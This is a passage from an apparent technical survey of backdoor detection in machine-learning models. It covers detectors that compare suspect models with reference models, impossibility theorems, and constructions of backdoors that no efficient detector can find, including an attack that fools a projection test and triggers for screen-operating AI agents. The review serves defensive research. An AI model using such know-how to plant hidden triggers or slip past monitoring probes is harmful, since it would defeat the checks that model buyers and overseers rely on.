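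But the generator was trained on images, so the method relies on data that somebody else collected. A generator trained on everyday photographs may produce poor triggers for a model that processes X-rays or radar images. The defender would then need a generator trained on more suitable data, which could be as hard to find as clean samples.

### Better references from suppliers

Some buyers can get better reference models instead of doing without them. An inspector can ask a supplier to train a model on a dataset the inspector already has, then compare it with a pool of trusted models trained on the same data. If the supplier also discloses the architecture and training settings, the inspector can match those in the pool too. This removes most of the differences that cause trained detectors to fail.

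As with other thresholds set from clean examples, an expected false-positive rate of 1% requires 99 trusted models. Training that many large models would be expensive. Wang and colleagues note that a defender who has a clean model for the same task may be able to use it instead of the suspect one. A trusted pool therefore makes more sense for an inspector who checks models from many suppliers than for a customer who wants one working model.

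The comparison is direct if the model the supplier trains on the known dataset is the one the customer will use. But if that model is only a test of the supplier, a dishonest supplier could train it properly and put the backdoor in the model it delivers later.

*Lie Detector* (2025) compares models from independent suppliers hired for the same task. It searches for inputs on which the models' internal features disagree, because a trigger should affect the backdoored model but not the other. Ordinary differences between two models can also produce disagreements, so the method then tests whether a suspected trigger behaves like a planted backdoor or like an input that exploits a weakness in the model.

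The customer needs no trusted model in advance, but must pay for the work at least twice. The suppliers must have independent data as well as independent owners. If they train on the same poisoned public dataset, their models could learn the same backdoor and agree on the triggered inputs.

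## What theory says about detecting backdoors without prior assumptions

Every detector described so far assumes something about triggers, clean data or other models. Researchers can weaken these assumptions, but theoretical work shows that they cannot remove all of them.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat backdoor detection as a choice between two explanations of the training data. Clean training examples, each an input with its label, follow a distribution $P_0$. The attacker's examples follow another distribution, $P_b$. If there was an attack, each of the $N$ training examples came from $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. The detector receives the trained model and $M$ extra clean samples from $P_0$, and must decide whether there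 was an attack. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, so its error is

$$R=\tfrac12\Pr(\text{it flags a clean model})+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{it passes a backdoored one}).$$

Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

No detector can find an attack that barely changes the data, so Pichler and colleagues consider only attacks that change it a lot. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_b$ assign to any set of examples. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Pichler and colleagues require it to be at least $1-\beta$ for some small $\beta$. A universal detector must keep its error at or below $\alpha$ for every such pair of distributions, without knowing anything else about the attacker.

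If there are infinitely many possible training examples, no universal detector can guarantee an error below 0.5. If the number of possible examples, $|\mathcal X|$, is finite, a universal detector can exist only if

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

For large $|\mathcal X|$ this is roughly $\sqrt{\beta|\mathcal X|\ln(1/2\alpha)}$. The table gives the minimum for an error of 10% and $\beta=0.001$. Iris is a small dataset of flower measurements, and Adult is a set of census records.

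| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum training set | Actual training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | about $10^{6}$ | about 60 | 150 |
| Adult | about $10^{22}$ | over $10^{9}$ | about 49,000 |
| MNIST | about $10^{1888}$ | about $10^{942}$ | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | about $10^{7398}$ | about $10^{3697}$ | 50,000 |

Iris is the only dataset small enough that the theorem does not rule out universal detection. The minimum applies even to a detector that sees the whole training set and knows $P_0$ exactly. That detector could train the model and draw the $M$ clean samples itself, so a detector that receives only the model and those samples cannot do better. Pichler and colleagues derive a similar limit for detectors that check one input at a time.

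### A hidden subset of numbers

The proof uses an attacker who draws training data from a hidden subset of the possible examples. Suppose each example is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, and all are equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 10,000 of these numbers at random and draws every training example from them. The total variation distance between the clean distribution and the attacker's is then 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

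The detector has no information about which numbers the attacker picked, so no single number is evidence of a backdoor. The only evidence is repeats, which appear sooner in draws from 10,000 numbers than in draws from a million. The best detector therefore flags any training set that contains a repeat.

| Training examples | Chance of a repeat in clean data | Chance of a repeat in the attacker's data | Detector's error |
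|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.9% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% | 31% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 87% | 8% |

Repeats become common once $N$ is around the square root of the subset's size, which is why the theorem's minimum grows with the square root of $|\mathcal X|$. There are so many possible CIFAR-10 images that the attacker can choose a subset whose samples practically never repeat.

The example also shows that the theorem counts some changes as attacks that a defender could safely ignore. Here the attacker has changed the data but gained no control over a model, since the numbers have no labels and there is no trigger. Natural photographs are also far from evenly spread over all possible images, so the worst case may be much harder than any real case.

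Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the attack does change a classifier. Their detector projects labelled points in a plane onto one direction and runs a standard statistical test on the projections. An attacker who knows the direction reverses the labels of some points and moves them so that the projections look the same as before. With about half of 150 points poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved, but the test did not detect the attack. A linear probe fails in the same way when a trigger doesn't change the activations along the probe's direction.

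When there are few enough possible examples, universal detection is possible. A detector that knows $P_0$ can count how often each example appears in the training set and compare the frequencies with $P_0$. It achieves an error of $\alpha$ if

$$N>\frac{|\mathcal X|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal X|}{\alpha}.$$

With 10% of the data poisoned, $\beta = 0.1$ and a target error of 5%, this condition requires about 37,000 training examples when only 10 distinct examples are possible, and about 5.1 million when 100 are possible. Even for black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, there are about $10^{30}$ possibilities.

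### What extra clean samples can do

The number of extra clean samples, $M$, does not appear in the impossibility bound, because clean samples provide information about $P_0$ and the bound applies even to a detector that knows $P_0$ perfectly. In the number example, a million more clean samples would confirm that clean numbers are evenly spread, but they would not help the detector guess the attacker's 10,000.

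Clean samples are more useful when the defender can rule out some attacks. Pichler and colleagues compare a detector that has the training set and clean samples with one that is also given both distributions exactly. With enough clean samples, the first detector can get arbitrarily close to the second's accuracy if the possible attacks are restricted enough that a detector can learn to recognise data from other distributions using only clean data. The restriction has to come from the defender's knowledge of the attacker or the data. The result also assumes access to the training set, so it does not apply to a defender who has only the model.

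Clean samples can also limit false alarms without any assumption about the attack. *RPP* (2026), which presents a detector for poisoned samples, proves that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha+1/(n+1)$ for a target rate $\alpha$ and $n$ clean calibration samples. With a 5% target, the bound is 10% for 19 samples, 6% for 99 and 5.1% for 999. As with other conformal thresholds, the bound is best read as an average over calibration sets, and it does not guarantee that the detector catches any triggers.

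*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Its detector changes the user's instruction, blurs parts of the screen, and measures how far each change moves the agent's internal state. A trigger should make that state depend less on the instruction or more on one part of the screen. The detector sets its threshold using scores from clean steps, which guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1% on new clean steps from the same source.

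The detector can catch a trigger only if the attack has one of the two expected effects. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a trigger that lets the agent respond normally to changed instructions and whose effect does not weaken when the detector blurs any one region. They also chose the form of the score after seeing all five kinds of attack in their tests, so knowledge of those attacks influenced the design even though they set the threshold without attack data.

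### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet. A model trained on these photographs became more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when a hat was added to it. The hat works as a trigger, but every poisoned photograph is still a correctly labelled picture of a cat.

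An attacker could plant a backdoor by adding pictures of dressed-up cats to a dataset, but an honest photographer could have collected the same pictures. The dataset and the resulting model would be identical in both cases, so examining them could not show whether anyone had planted a backdoor. To decide, a detector has to assume something about which features belong in the data.

An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports more of these natural trojans in models that nobody had poisoned.

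Existing defences avoid the problem by making assumptions, often without stating them. Some assume poisoned examples form a separate group in a network's internal features, and others assume the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that attackers can design triggers to violate either assumption.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly a model favours the given label, on average, for examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ of its training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

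$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

A working backdoor must be a strong feature at some point as poisoned images are added. If 100 poisoned images raise the model's score for the attacker's label from −4 to 6, they add 0.1 each on average, so at least one must add that much. A natural feature could be stronger, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so there would be no reason to prefer a defence that finds the planted one. This argument is reasonable for a defender who wants a safe model, but less so for one who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data.

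To find the strongest feature, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of the images. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image affects the model's output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another. The method needs no clean data or outside reference models, but it needs the suspect training set and a great deal of computing.

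Across eight attacks, the resulting suspicion scores had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.96. The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% for one attack) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Because the method removes a fixed share of images, it would also remove some from an unpoisoned dataset.

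The researchers also used the true labels to check whether the trigger was the strongest feature. By this measure, AUC was at least 0.97 for seven attacks but only 0.61 for one that poisoned 5% of the images. Half of that training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the model to learn the trigger so well that another example made no difference. Training on 30% of the images, about 750 of them poisoned, raised the AUC to 0.99. A defender without the true labels might not have noticed the problem.

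### Assuming that the attacker cannot choose the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study input-level detection in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, assuming that the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker first picks a function. After learning the trigger, the attacker produces a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

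If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could make the two cases look alike, because either function could pass as the original. If the trigger is random, the defender can use the suspect function to label some random inputs, train a new model on them, and check whether the two agree on the input in question. A small training sample will probably contain none of the altered inputs, so the new model should usually give the original function's answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. BaDExpert's repaired copy serves a similar purpose.

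This works when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible way. The proof gives a failure probability of about $15d\varepsilon$, or 1.5% when $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million. Large networks can have VC dimensions in the millions or more, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change an extremely small fraction of answers. The general method can also be impractically slow. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient method (one whose running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size) works for all functions that small computer circuits can compute.

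### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Model-level detection faces a similar barrier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm with only query access can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. For a defender who can also read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain networks with random features or a single hidden layer, and it assumes that particular lattice or graph problems are hard to solve.

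*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended the second result to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. If a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection is hard, no efficient detector can reliably tell the paper's backdoored model from a clean model with random noise added to some of its weights. In the paper's tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to being right 56% of the time.

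Because the comparison is with noisy clean models, a defender might still tell the backdoored model from ordinary clean models by recognising the noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy clean models classify every image as the original did, so a sound detector should not reject them. That is correct in principle, but a model store might accept those false alarms if honest suppliers rarely add such noise. The attack also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to about 8 percentage points, which a customer could notice.

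*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoored networks that even a detector with unlimited computing time could barely distinguish from honestly trained ones, because their weights have almost the same distribution. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Honest networks of this kind have such inputs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The result requires a fixed random first layer and restrictions on the later ones, so it does not cover most networks in use.

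Backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data are easier to study. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker's training process learned this rule from examples, so the defender can run the same process. However, the proof requires labelled triggered inputs, which defenders rarely have, and it does not show that a defender can discover that a backdoor exists.

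### Why measured AUCs can still be high

The high AUCs of trained detectors are consistent with Pichler and colleagues' theorem. The theorem concerns the worst attack for each detector, while a measured AUC describes performance on the attacks and models in one test. Most of the tested attacks were ordinary data poisoning, which is not guaranteed to be hard to detect.

Suppose the attacker in the number example always uses one of 100 subsets, and the defender has a list of them. Twenty training examples are then enough for almost perfect detection, because the chance that 20 clean numbers all fall within a single listed subset is at most $100\times0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-38}$. If the attacker picks a subset that isn't on the list, the error returns to 49%.

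A trained detector's reference set is its assumption about the attacker and the data, and the detector is accurate only where that assumption holds. MNTD's random attack sampling covers many more attacks but still leaves some out, such as the Android backdoor that protected a single malware family and reduced MNTD's AUC to near chance.

Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that ArcGen's defender knows the overall distribution of the target's training data, but not the attack method. The choice of attacks for the backdoored reference models is a further assumption.

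The assumption also covers how people train clean models. Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two clean models, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Both were trained at a quarter of the learning rate of the models used to measure the detector's false-positive rate.
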